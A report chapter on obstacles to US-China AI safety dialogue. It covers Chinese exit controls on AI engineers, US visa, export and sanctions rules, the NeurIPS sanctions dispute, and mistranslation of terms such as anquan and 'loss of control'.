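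It is unclear whether private AI companies hold their engineers' passports, because accounts of the May story differ. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Bloomberg and describes top engineers handing their passports to their employers. In the version ThePrint carried, only state-owned enterprises hold passports, and staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad. Some private companies may well hold passports and require approval, but the evidence for the approval requirement is better.

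On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the permission requirement now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the story. Bloomberg cautioned that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether every listed person's family was affected. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already notified several specialists about their relatives' travel, and officials planned to lengthen the list over time. The rule makes more sense as a way to ensure that engineers return to China than as protection against leaks, since a spouse seldom knows how to train a model.

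The Journal and Bloomberg published consistent accounts over nineteen months, so at least some private AI staff probably need approval to travel abroad. Nobody outside the government knows how many do, which agency decides, or how often it refuses.

### The Manus case

Beijing tried to keep people as well as technology in China when the American company Meta bought Manus for $2 billion. Manus is an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the purchase, the Financial Times reported in March 2026. In April, officials demanded that Meta unwind the deal. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) treats the Manus case and the approval requirement as parts of the same effort to keep AI expertise in China.

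The company's move to Singapore did not protect its founders once they were in China. Other Chinese engineers who work abroad could conclude that visiting home is risky, and some may then avoid meetings in China as well.

But the Manus affair did not start the travel controls. The advice to avoid America came a year earlier, and Bloomberg's sources said the approval requirement was not necessarily connected to the affair. The affair probably made officials more willing to act on a worry they already had.

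### The exit-and-entry regulations

Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation, State Council Decree No. 841, on 22 July 2026, and the government published it on 31 July (The Star, *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15*, 2026). Many of its 19 articles have little to do with AI, such as those on safety warnings for tourists and the registration of visa agents. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the first seven articles in Chinese and English. Article 4 lists three grounds on which the authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country.

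| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after embassies or similar bodies verify the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
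| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another State Council department | None stated |

The third ground matters most for AI staff, and it is the only one without a time limit. A ministry could therefore keep an engineer in China for more than three years, which is the limit for someone who committed a crime abroad.

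This ground requires a violation. BNN Bloomberg's summary omits that condition, saying that the rules bar citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security". Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not stop someone merely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. If they are right, the approval requirement that Bloomberg described must have another basis, such as internal instructions to companies.

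CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export-control information, reads the regulation more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定*. It thinks the regulation gives a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. The wording of Article 4 favours Song and Guan's narrower reading. That reading may not help an engineer much in practice, because the 2012 law on exit and entry, which remains in force, already lets State Council departments stop anyone who might endanger national security from leaving. The authorities barred the Manus founders from leaving six months before the new regulation took effect.

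Other rules, which can change, also determine what counts as a violation. If Beijing adopts its proposed AI additions to the export-control list, an engineer could need a licence to explain abroad something she can discuss freely today. The third ground would then cover more people without an amendment to Article 4.

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The article does not set up its own appeal body. Under China's general law on administrative reconsideration, a challenge to a ministry's decision goes first to that ministry and can then go to court. These remedies are of little use to someone who never received the notice, and a technology case is the kind in which a ministry would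 invoke national security.

The regulation also affects foreign visitors. Under Article 5, foreigners who give false information in a visa application or at the border can be banned from entering China for one to five years. The same range applies to foreigners whom China has punished for certain border offences. Immigration officers must also enforce entry bans on people on China's countermeasures list, unreliable entity list or list of malicious entities, and the regulation again sets no length for these bans. An American researcher whose employer has angered Beijing would want to check these lists before accepting an invitation to Shanghai.

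Some foreign researchers will also hesitate to visit China because of the detention of Min Zin, an American citizen and expert on Myanmar. Chinese authorities took him into custody in Yunnan province on 3 June 2026. The US government calls his detention wrongful, while the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore cited the case as a sign of how widely China might restrict departures. Min Zin does not work on AI, so his case is weak evidence of how China would treat a visiting AI researcher, but a university's travel office may not make that distinction.

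### Beijing's reasons and its assurance

Officials explained the regulation in a published question-and-answer document, which Zhitongcaijing (2026) reproduced in translation. They said that as more Chinese people travelled, more fell victim to fraud or left under false pretences to work in gambling and telephone scams, while others illegally transferred technology once abroad. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, said in September that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity and do not affect ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story.

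The assurance is probably true for most Chinese travellers. It is less reassuring for AI engineers, because the same people who worry about leaks decide whether a trip is legitimate. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, argued that the rules "legalize" border practices that had no legal basis before and give officers more discretion. Taiwan has its own dispute with Beijing, which regards Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens, but the Manus bans partly support his argument. Chong expects outsiders to learn how Beijing will use its "wide remit" only once there are cases.

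The government has not acknowledged the approval requirement, so it has given no public reason for it. According to the Journal's sources, officials gave the earlier advice because they feared that experts abroad might reveal how far China had progressed, and that another country might detain them as a bargaining chip (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, Reuters).

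The second fear has a precedent in the case of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her in December 2018 at the request of the United States. Trump said that month that he might intervene in her case if it would help him get a trade deal. The case kept her in Vancouver for almost three years.

Fear of leaks is also reasonable, though travel limits are a poor way to prevent them. A foreign company can recruit an engineer by video call, and an engineer who wants to sell secrets can send them from home. The limits may even encourage departures. Bloomberg warned that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough for the list. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that incentives matter more than coercion in keeping talent.

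### From invitation to departure

Suppose a research group in London invites a senior safety researcher from a Hangzhou company to a closed two-day workshop on how to test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The group first writes a letter of invitation. Under Article 3, whoever issues the letter is responsible for its accuracy and must help the authorities verify it. Immigration officers may also ask the traveller for documents and electronic data. Organisers of Track 2 meetings like to keep their agendas and guest lists private so that people will speak freely. But if they leave details out of the letter to avoid showing Chinese officials who else is coming, the officials are likely to ask questions.

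The researcher then asks her employer. Song and Guan advise technology companies to keep written records of staff travel, set clear limits on what each person may discuss, and consider whether a conversation abroad could itself count as a transfer of controlled technology. A talk about dangerous capabilities can easily stray into how the company trained its model. The company gains little from the workshop and could get into serious trouble over it, so its easiest course is to refuse or send someone from the policy department who doesn't know the technical details.

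If the researcher is on the government's list, she also needs official approval. No published rules specify the application form, the processing time or the criteria for approval. The event has a fixed date, so getting no answer in time has the same result as a refusal. Her husband may also need approval to travel with her.

She could still be stopped at the airport. Border officers enforce formal exit bans, and Song and Guan, writing about public officials, note that another authority can impose a ban even when the person's organisation has approved the trip. If a ministry has withheld notice on security grounds, she might learn of the ban only at the passport desk. Officers could also stop her for making a false statement, such as saying she is going on holiday to avoid awkward questions.

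If the 2025 advice still applies, a Chinese AI researcher who attends an AI governance workshop in London must afterwards tell the authorities whom she met and what she did. Many such workshops follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. She cannot follow that rule and also give a full account at home. Other participants who have read about the debriefings will be careful around her.

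The employer or the approving agency is most likely to stop a trip, and neither needs a formal ban to do so. A company can decide that its engineer is too busy to travel. The organisers in London would then receive a polite apology and could not tell why the engineer was not coming.

### Who still travels

Published accounts describe very few people who declined or cancelled trips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and that the founder of another major AI start-up, whom it did not name, cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Only the second case clearly involved government pressure. Liang rarely appears in public even in China and may simply not have wanted to go.

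No one has publicly described withdrawing from an AI safety dialogue because of the approval requirement or the new regulation, so the effect on governance talks is an inference from how the controls work. The inference is fairly strong, because the controls apply to the people a technical dialogue most needs, and those people have good reason not to complain to a foreign journalist. But some Chinese invitees miss conferences for other reasons, such as money, dates or the destination country's visa.

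Bloomberg's reports indicate that China's own controls fall on the elite first, so a little-known student may find it easier to attend a workshop than the chief scientist of a famous laboratory would. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a digest of a Channel NewsAsia article, Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, suggested a different pattern, in which elite researchers and founders might keep the connections and money to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers moved less. That may be true of visas and careers.

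Li also said that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the practical knowledge people pick up by working together and seldom write down. An engineer might know, for example, which safety tests a model passes only because its training data included similar questions. A foreign safety researcher would hope to learn this from her, and a security official in Beijing has reason to see it as an advantage worth keeping.

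Chinese officials, retired diplomats and scholars whose institutes send them abroad for work can still travel most easily to discuss AI. In Paris, while Liang stayed at home, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, spoke on a panel. Scholars at state universities often need permission too, but their institutions have experience in getting it. These travellers can explain what Beijing might accept, but they usually cannot explain how a particular company's model behaved in recent tests.

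This could mislead the Americans in two ways. They may conclude that China does little technical work on safety, when in fact the people who do it did not attend. And when an engineer from a leading company does come, they may assume that the government has approved her message. If it has, her remarks would be better evidence of official thinking than of her colleagues' private worries.

AI staff could join a video call without crossing the border, but the export rules would still apply to any controlled technique they described. The published reports don't make clear whether the approval requirement covers trips to Hong Kong, which has its own border with the mainland.

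## American visas, sanctions and security rules

A Chinese engineer who gets permission to leave her country may still not get an American visa. If she gets one, American law limits what her hosts may tell her, and some of the Americans she would like to meet need permission of their own. Congress and federal agencies wrote most of these rules to stop spying and the transfer of military technology, with little thought for talks about AI safety.

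### Who gets a visa

The best-known restriction on Chinese researchers is President Trump's *Proclamation 10043* (2020). It bars Chinese citizens from study or research above undergraduate level on a student (F) or exchange (J) visa if they have ever studied at, worked for or done research for an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", or if such an organisation funds them. The proclamation defines the strategy as acquiring foreign technology and using it to strengthen China's armed forces.

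A past link to one of the organisations covered is enough for a visa refusal, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong. On a refusal sheet that China Daily obtained in 2021 for *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, an official gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology". An engineer who left that university years ago and now tests models for dangerous behaviour could be refused for the same reason. The State Department has not published a list of the organisations covered, so applicants have to guess whether theirs is included.

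The proclamation does not cover the ordinary business visa used for a two-day workshop. But consulates can send any application from a scientist in a sensitive field to other agencies for a security check, and some of these checks have taken more than a year, which is longer than the notice most workshops give.

The government has released only partial figures on refusals. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that the government revoked more than 1,000 visas in the proclamation's first four months. In fiscal year 2021 it refused another 1,964, equal to about 2% of the visas it issued to Chinese students, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. Only 47 people overcame a refusal that year, according to The PIE News. CSET had estimated, with low confidence, that the policy would block 3,000 to 5,000 students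 a year. The official count is lower, but it leaves out people who expected a refusal and never applied. The figures also cover all subjects and do not show how many of these people worked on AI or AI safety.

President Biden kept the proclamation, and it has no end date. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but that August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Under Trump's second administration, consulates also examine what student and exchange applicants have posted online. In December 2025 they extended this to skilled workers on H-1B visas, which many AI companies use to hire foreigners, according to Employment Law Worldview's *US Immigration Vetting Initiatives*.

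In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security tried to impose a rule limiting students and exchange visitors to stays of four years, after which they would have had to apply for more time. Previously they could remain until they finished their courses, and many doctorates take longer than four years. A federal judge, Dennis Saylor, suspended the rule in September and struck it down on 16 November, as 中国侨网's *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限* (2026) reported from an AFP story. He wrote that the department was trying to discourage an activity that Congress had wanted to encourage. The government has appealed.

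The State Department issued 46% fewer student visas to Chinese applicants between May and August 2025 than in the same months of 2017, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026), which cites the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. Refusals cannot explain the whole fall, because Chinese universities have improved and some students no longer want to go. The fall will matter for future talks because many of the Chinese experts who now explain American thinking in Beijing studied in the United States, and fewer of their successors will have done so.

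### What Americans may tell a visitor

Under the Commerce Department's export rules, an American who tells a Chinese visitor controlled technical information has exported it to China, even if both are in a seminar room in Boston. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Letting the visitor look at a screen or access source code can also count. The rules consider a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and they treat holders of American green cards like Americans.

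These rules do not cover most scientific contact because they exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A talk at a conference open to the public counts as publication. A researcher can therefore describe a published method for testing whether a model deceives its users, but would need a licence to explain an unpublished technique for making advanced chips.

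This is awkward for closed Track 2 meetings, because an unpublished detail that would be exempt in a public lecture may not be exempt in a private conversation. Suppose a Chinese participant asks how an American company detects problems while training a model across tens of thousands of chips. A useful answer might reveal how the company connects those chips, and an engineer who is unsure what the law permits will say less than it allows.

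Cybersecurity raises a similar difficulty. The rules control some technology for developing software that breaks into other systems, but they exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response. A warning over the incident channel should therefore be lawful. A briefing on how testers got a model to write working attack code might need a licence, even though both governments have said they worry about models writing such code.

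The law leaves considerable room for talk about AI safety because much of the field publishes its methods. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of the most capable closed models, but Trump's Commerce Department dropped it that May. Commercial secrecy and fear of making a mistake probably keep American engineers from talking more often than the export rules do.

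Meeting in Hong Kong would not relax the rules. The United States treats the city as part of China for export control purposes, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Sanctions and entity lists

The US government keeps several lists of foreign organisations, and people often confuse them. Huawei is on more than one, but none of its listings bars American scientists from reviewing its papers.

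| List | Agency | What it restricts | Effect on a shared meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Nearly all dealings, including services | Organisers may have to exclude those listed |
| Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | Trading in the companies' securities | None directly |
| Entity List | Commerce | Exports of controlled goods and technology without a licence | Participants may share only uncontrolled or published material |
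| Chinese military companies | Defense | Pentagon purchases | None directly |

The SDN list is the strictest by far. The Treasury uses it mostly against terrorists, drug traffickers and hostile officials, and it includes some Hong Kong officials. Even so, the law on meetings with listed people is unsettled. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an anonymous but careful analysis, the Treasury accepted in a 2024 court settlement that letting a listed person speak at a public conference is not necessarily a forbidden service, subject to several conditions, such as no payments and no technical help. No court has decided whether peer review is a service.

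The US government has backed away from restricting scientific publishing before. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the government added the company to the Entity List, then lifted the ban when the Commerce Department explained that peer review was allowed.

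China's leading AI start-ups could soon face the same confusion. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had still not listed any maker of open-weight models over distillation. If DeepSeek were listed, American researchers could still discuss published work with its engineers, but many of their employers' lawyers would probably tell them not to.

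### The NeurIPS conference

Organizers of private dialogues publish no attendance figures, so the effects of these rules are easier to see at a large scientific conference. A foundation in California runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the biggest conference in machine learning. Researchers at Tsinghua University co-wrote 390 of its papers in 2025, more than those at any other institution, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

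In 2025 NeurIPS had a second official site for the first time, in Mexico City, alongside the main one in San Diego. NeurIPS announced that it added the site because of "skyrocketing attendance" and the trouble some participants had had in getting visas, but it did not say which nationalities had struggled. Authors who could not travel to San Diego had priority. According to the page for NeurIPS's *Mexico City Satellite Conference*, the site held about 500 people, with eight workshops and about 240 posters. The conference as a whole draws tens of thousands of people. Chinese citizens without an American visa generally need a visa for Mexico too.

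The organisers moved the main NeurIPS conference to Sydney for 2026, where it opens on 6 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) asked authors which site they preferred and planned to allocate places at oversubscribed sites by a partly random draw that took account of need. Of the 102 workshops, 48 are in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta, according to the NeurIPS workshop announcement. Almost three-quarters are therefore outside the United States, but this share is a poor measure of how many people avoid the country because it also depends on how many rooms each venue has. There is no known public count of authors who have missed NeurIPS for lack of a visa.

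Adding sites could not prevent the conference's dispute over sanctions, because American law applies to the Californian foundation wherever it holds the conference. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook telling authors that the law barred the conference from accepting papers from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers more than the SDN list. Read literally, the new policy would have shut out companies such as Huawei.

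The China Computer Federation called for a boycott two days later. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential official body, then stopped funding trips to the conference and said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assessed scientists. WIRED found that at least six researchers, not all of them in China, publicly turned down senior reviewing roles. One of them, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, had done the job every year since 2020.

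On 27 March the organisers narrowed the ban. It now applied only to the SDN list, as in earlier years, according to Baptista, a Reuters correspondent in Shanghai. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool that covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. Papers were not due until May, so the original wording probably did not stop any Chinese author from submitting.

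The Chinese penalty outlasted the American mistake. In mid-April the science association still refused to count NeurIPS papers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process told the magazine that many colleagues would not submit for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. The organisers did little to clarify the rule. In a later version of the NeurIPS handbook, the entry on eligible institutions is a single line that refers readers to State Department guidelines, although the Treasury runs the SDN list.

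Evidence is mixed on whether American and Chinese scientists are collaborating less. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million publications and found that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. But an earlier WIRED analysis found that American and Chinese researchers largely kept working together on NeurIPS papers. No American law forbids giving a talk at a Chinese university, but Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that some Americans now wonder whether they should give one.

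### When Americans want to travel

Some Americans need permission to go to China or to work with Chinese colleagues. A 2016 directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires people with security clearances to report private foreign trips in advance and get approval. This covers many government AI specialists and some company staff who work on defence contracts.

Since 2011 Congress has barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps to write the administration's AI policy, from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless it first certifies that no sensitive technology will leak. The rule, called the Wolf Amendment, is better known for keeping NASA from working with China's space programme. It gives the White House another reason to leave AI talks to the Treasury.

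Congress has also restricted access to the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Since April 2025, Chinese citizens have needed a special waiver to enter their non-public areas. Government nuclear specialists have helped American companies test whether AI models reveal weapons knowledge, so these laboratories employ people who could explain such tests to Chinese colleagues. They would have to do so elsewhere, and secrecy laws would prevent them from sharing the most useful details.

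Travel rules vary more among universities. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run security programmes that include rules on foreign travel. Texas went much further in November 2024, when Governor Greg Abbott barred employees of state agencies and public universities from travelling for work to countries the federal government designates as foreign adversaries. The federal definition of China includes Hong Kong, so a professor at the University of Texas could not attend a workshop there as part of her job, although a professor at a private university such as Stanford could.

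Rules on devices limit what travelers can do at meetings. Government agencies and many universities tell staff to leave their usual laptops and phones at home and take clean ones, because border officers or hotel thieves could copy the contents. An engineer with an empty laptop cannot run a test for the other side and can only describe it. AI companies have the same worry about model weights and internal code, though they rarely publish their travel policies.

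The State Department's travel advice is not binding, but employers and insurers take it into account. In November 2024 the department lowered its warning for mainland China from "reconsider travel" to "exercise increased caution", the second of four levels. It still cited arbitrary enforcement of local laws, including exit bans on the mainland. The change made trips easier to approve, since many universities ask for a special review only at the third level. It also left the mainland and Hong Kong at the same official level, though a traveller might still have felt safer in one than the other.

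### The security case, and whom the rules exclude

These rules respond to a real threat. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Some Chinese scientists have also hidden military affiliations when applying for visas. American officials have good reason to be cautious, because they may never learn what harm was done by someone they should have kept out.

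However, the rules are poorly suited to the known cases. Ding already worked for Google in California when he copied the files, so stricter checks on conference visitors would not have stopped him. The distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September took place over the internet. Better security inside the companies would have done more against both without keeping anyone away from a workshop.

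Defenders of Proclamation 10043 say it is narrow. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, described its targets as "a small subset" of Chinese applicants, according to the American Institute of Physics, and the refusal figures partly support him. But the proclamation applies to people based on where they have studied or worked, and several of China's strongest technical universities also do military research. Some of their graduates will be working on AI safety. Nobody has published evidence of how many of these researchers the United States has turned away.

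The government could admit them without changing the proclamation, which already exempts researchers in fields that would not help China's military and anyone whose entry is in the American national interest. The Secretary of State could decide that certain work on AI safety qualifies. Choosing which work would be the hard part. Research on keeping models honest seems fairly safe, but someone who learns to test a model for hacking skills also learns to bring those skills out. A sensible exemption would name particular topics and still require checks on each applicant.

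### American and Chinese controls compared

The United States mostly restricts entry and what its people may share, while China mostly restricts departures, through exit bans and an unpublished approval system. A Chinese engineer without an American visa can still go to Paris or Singapore, but one whom the Chinese government bars from leaving cannot travel abroad at all. Most American AI researchers can fly to Shanghai without asking their government for permission.

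American rules are also easier to see and challenge. Universities and unions took the limit on student stays to court and won within three months, at least for now. Nobody can bring such a case against a Chinese approval requirement that Beijing has never acknowledged. The contrast is weaker for visa refusals. According to some of the refusal sheets that China Daily saw, applicants could not appeal the decision, and they had no list to check their universities against.

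Chinese and American restrictions can both apply to the same meeting. An engineer from Hangzhou may need Beijing's permission as well as an American visa to attend a workshop in San Francisco. Moving the workshop to Singapore would remove the need for an American visa, but she might still need Beijing's permission, and the American participants would still have to follow US export rules.

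## Language and translation in AI talks

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security", which English speakers in the field usually separate. Safety means preventing accidents and harmful behaviour by the system itself, while security means stopping attackers, spies and thieves. If the engineer from Hangzhou reaches the workshop in Singapore, she will probably have to speak English there, and any work she has done on *anquan* will have to be described with one word or the other.

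### Anquan

Translators have never settled on one English word for *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese white paper on AI uses "security", even in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's warnings, which English-speaking researchers would now call safety concerns. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses "safety" in its title but "security" in a commitment to equal emphasis on "development and security". *State of AI Safety in China*, by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI risk, uses "safety" because that is the English name of the field that studies risks from frontier models.

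The translation of *anquan* affects what Americans think Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which their English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence that developers in China and elsewhere agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville, disputes this. Colville points to *anquan* standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025 and that ten of the 17 companies helped to draft. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly.

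Colville shows that political content is a large part of what a Chinese company must test for by law, but not that it is all companies care about. The standard CSET translated under a similar title also covers algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, and a company can worry about biological weapons without a regulator telling it to. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, told China Media Project in an interview that the Communist Party used to mean mostly ideological and political stability when it wrote about AI *anquan*, but had begun to use the term for potential catastrophes as well. The older meaning is still in use, so a Chinese company could truthfully say that its model had passed an *anquan* test when many of the questions were about politics, and an American who heard "safety test" would imagine something quite different.

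American usage has also been shifting. Washington dropped "safety" from the name of its testing body in 2025, and in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Xiao mostly writes "safety and security", which is a sensible way to avoid choosing the wrong word. But a negotiator who signs a text containing both words still doesn't know which of the two the other side intends to deliver.

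### One formula in two translations

Chinese officials often say that AI must be 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), translates the formula as "safe, reliable, and controllable". Xi called for these three qualities, together with fairness, in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

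"Secure" is just as defensible. Xiao quotes Xi as calling, in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, for AI that is "secure and controllable". Both translations appear in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Drawing on the Chinese text of a government paper on autonomous weapons, it says acceptable weapons should be "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably used". Two pages later it quotes the same paper in English, where the weapons must be "secure, reliable, manageable".

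A translator could justify either version, but they suggest different commitments.

| | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | "Secure, reliable and manageable" |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 | Developers test for accidents and dangerous behaviour | Operators keep out attackers, thieves and forbidden content |
| 可靠 | The model behaves consistently in unfamiliar conditions | The service keeps running, even if a foreign supplier withdraws |
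| 可控 | A person can interrupt the model or shut it down | The authorities can supervise the model and its suppliers |

An American who reads the first version could ask for test results and proof that the off switch works. A government could satisfy much of the second version by keeping foreign products out. According to Xiao, Alibaba banned Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. The ban would count as compliance under the second version but be irrelevant under the first.

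The second reading reflects an earlier trade dispute. In 2014 Chinese regulators told banks to buy technology that was 安全可控, "secure and controllable". American business groups complained that the rules would force suppliers to hand over source code and favour Chinese competitors, and the regulators suspended them the next year. American trade officials who remember that dispute may take the phrase as protectionist when a Chinese engineer uses it to mean that a system can be switched off.

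Drafters can avoid translation problems by stating what someone must do. For example, "The developer must be able to shut the model down within ten minutes" is hard to mistranslate. Such specific requirements are also harder to agree on, which is one reason diplomats prefer general adjectives.

### Alignment, loss of control and governance

Engineers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The usual Chinese term is 价值对齐, "value alignment", which raises the question of whose values. Chinese regulations partly settle this for some companies by requiring them to test their chatbots against core socialist values. An American and a Chinese researcher could use the same alignment method and still disagree about whether the resulting model was aligned.

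"Loss of control" has a ready Chinese equivalent, 失控 (*shikong*), but experts in the two countries define it differently. Brookings' *Glossary of Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines it as meaning that "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Tsinghua definition also includes a system that fails to pursue the objectives people intended, even if they can still switch it off. Under the same heading, Tsinghua lists terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would normally call that misuse, because the model is doing what its user asks. If the incident channel covered "loss of control" without defining it, Chinese officials might report such a case and American officials might not.

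English-speaking experts also lack an agreed meaning for "control", so better translation would not settle the question. Müller and Snell (2026) found that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often do not define control. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Tsinghua entry, found no established definition in Chinese either. He suggests borrowing the tests used in international law to decide when a state controls an armed group. Those tests were designed to establish which state is responsible for the group's actions, whereas an engineer wants to know whether anyone can stop the AI system.

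"Governance", or 治理 (*zhili*), causes a less obvious misunderstanding. In English it usually suggests rules and oversight, but TC260's framework includes "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" among its principles of safety governance. A Chinese delegation that agrees to discuss governance may therefore expect to discuss China's right to develop AI and its access to chips, which the Americans have kept off the agenda. The related English word "governability" can also be misunderstood. The American experts use the Pentagon's wording and define it partly as the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves.

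### How the two governments described the May agreement

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Domino Theory quoted him. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry, who announced the agreement after the visit, said the two countries should promote AI's development and governance for the benefit of humanity, but did not mention non-state actors.

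Chinese institutions published several English versions of Guo's remark. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), the official transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guo says AI should contribute to "social progress and the common welfare of the international community". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) has "the progress of human civilization" instead of "social progress". *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, has "human progress and the common good". The translators chose different words, but none of the versions resembles Bessent's aim, so translation explains almost none of the difference in purpose.

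Translation could explain a smaller difference in wording. The ministry and CGTN wrote that the presidents had agreed to "launch" a dialogue, while Xinhua wrote that they had agreed to "hold" one. "Launch" implies a series of meetings, but "hold" could refer to a single meeting. Bessent's word "protocol" is also hard to translate into Chinese. 议定书 means a treaty document, like the Kyoto Protocol, while 规程 means a set of working procedures. He probably meant the second, since he later said that the incident channel was nothing like a treaty.

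Some of the remaining gap comes from policy differences. Beijing has long wanted AI talks to cover development and to serve countries beyond the two leading powers, and Guo's sentence allows for both. Bessent's aim would keep Chinese complaints about chips out of the talks. But the two governments do not disagree about non-state actors. In Shanghai that July, Xi called for countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use", and the conference chair's statement named terrorists and criminal networks. Xiao, who considers misuse by such groups the most promising subject for early cooperation, complains that Beijing has published no clear agenda and so lets Americans shape the story. Much of the difference in May arose because one official was describing a plan while another was reciting a general purpose.

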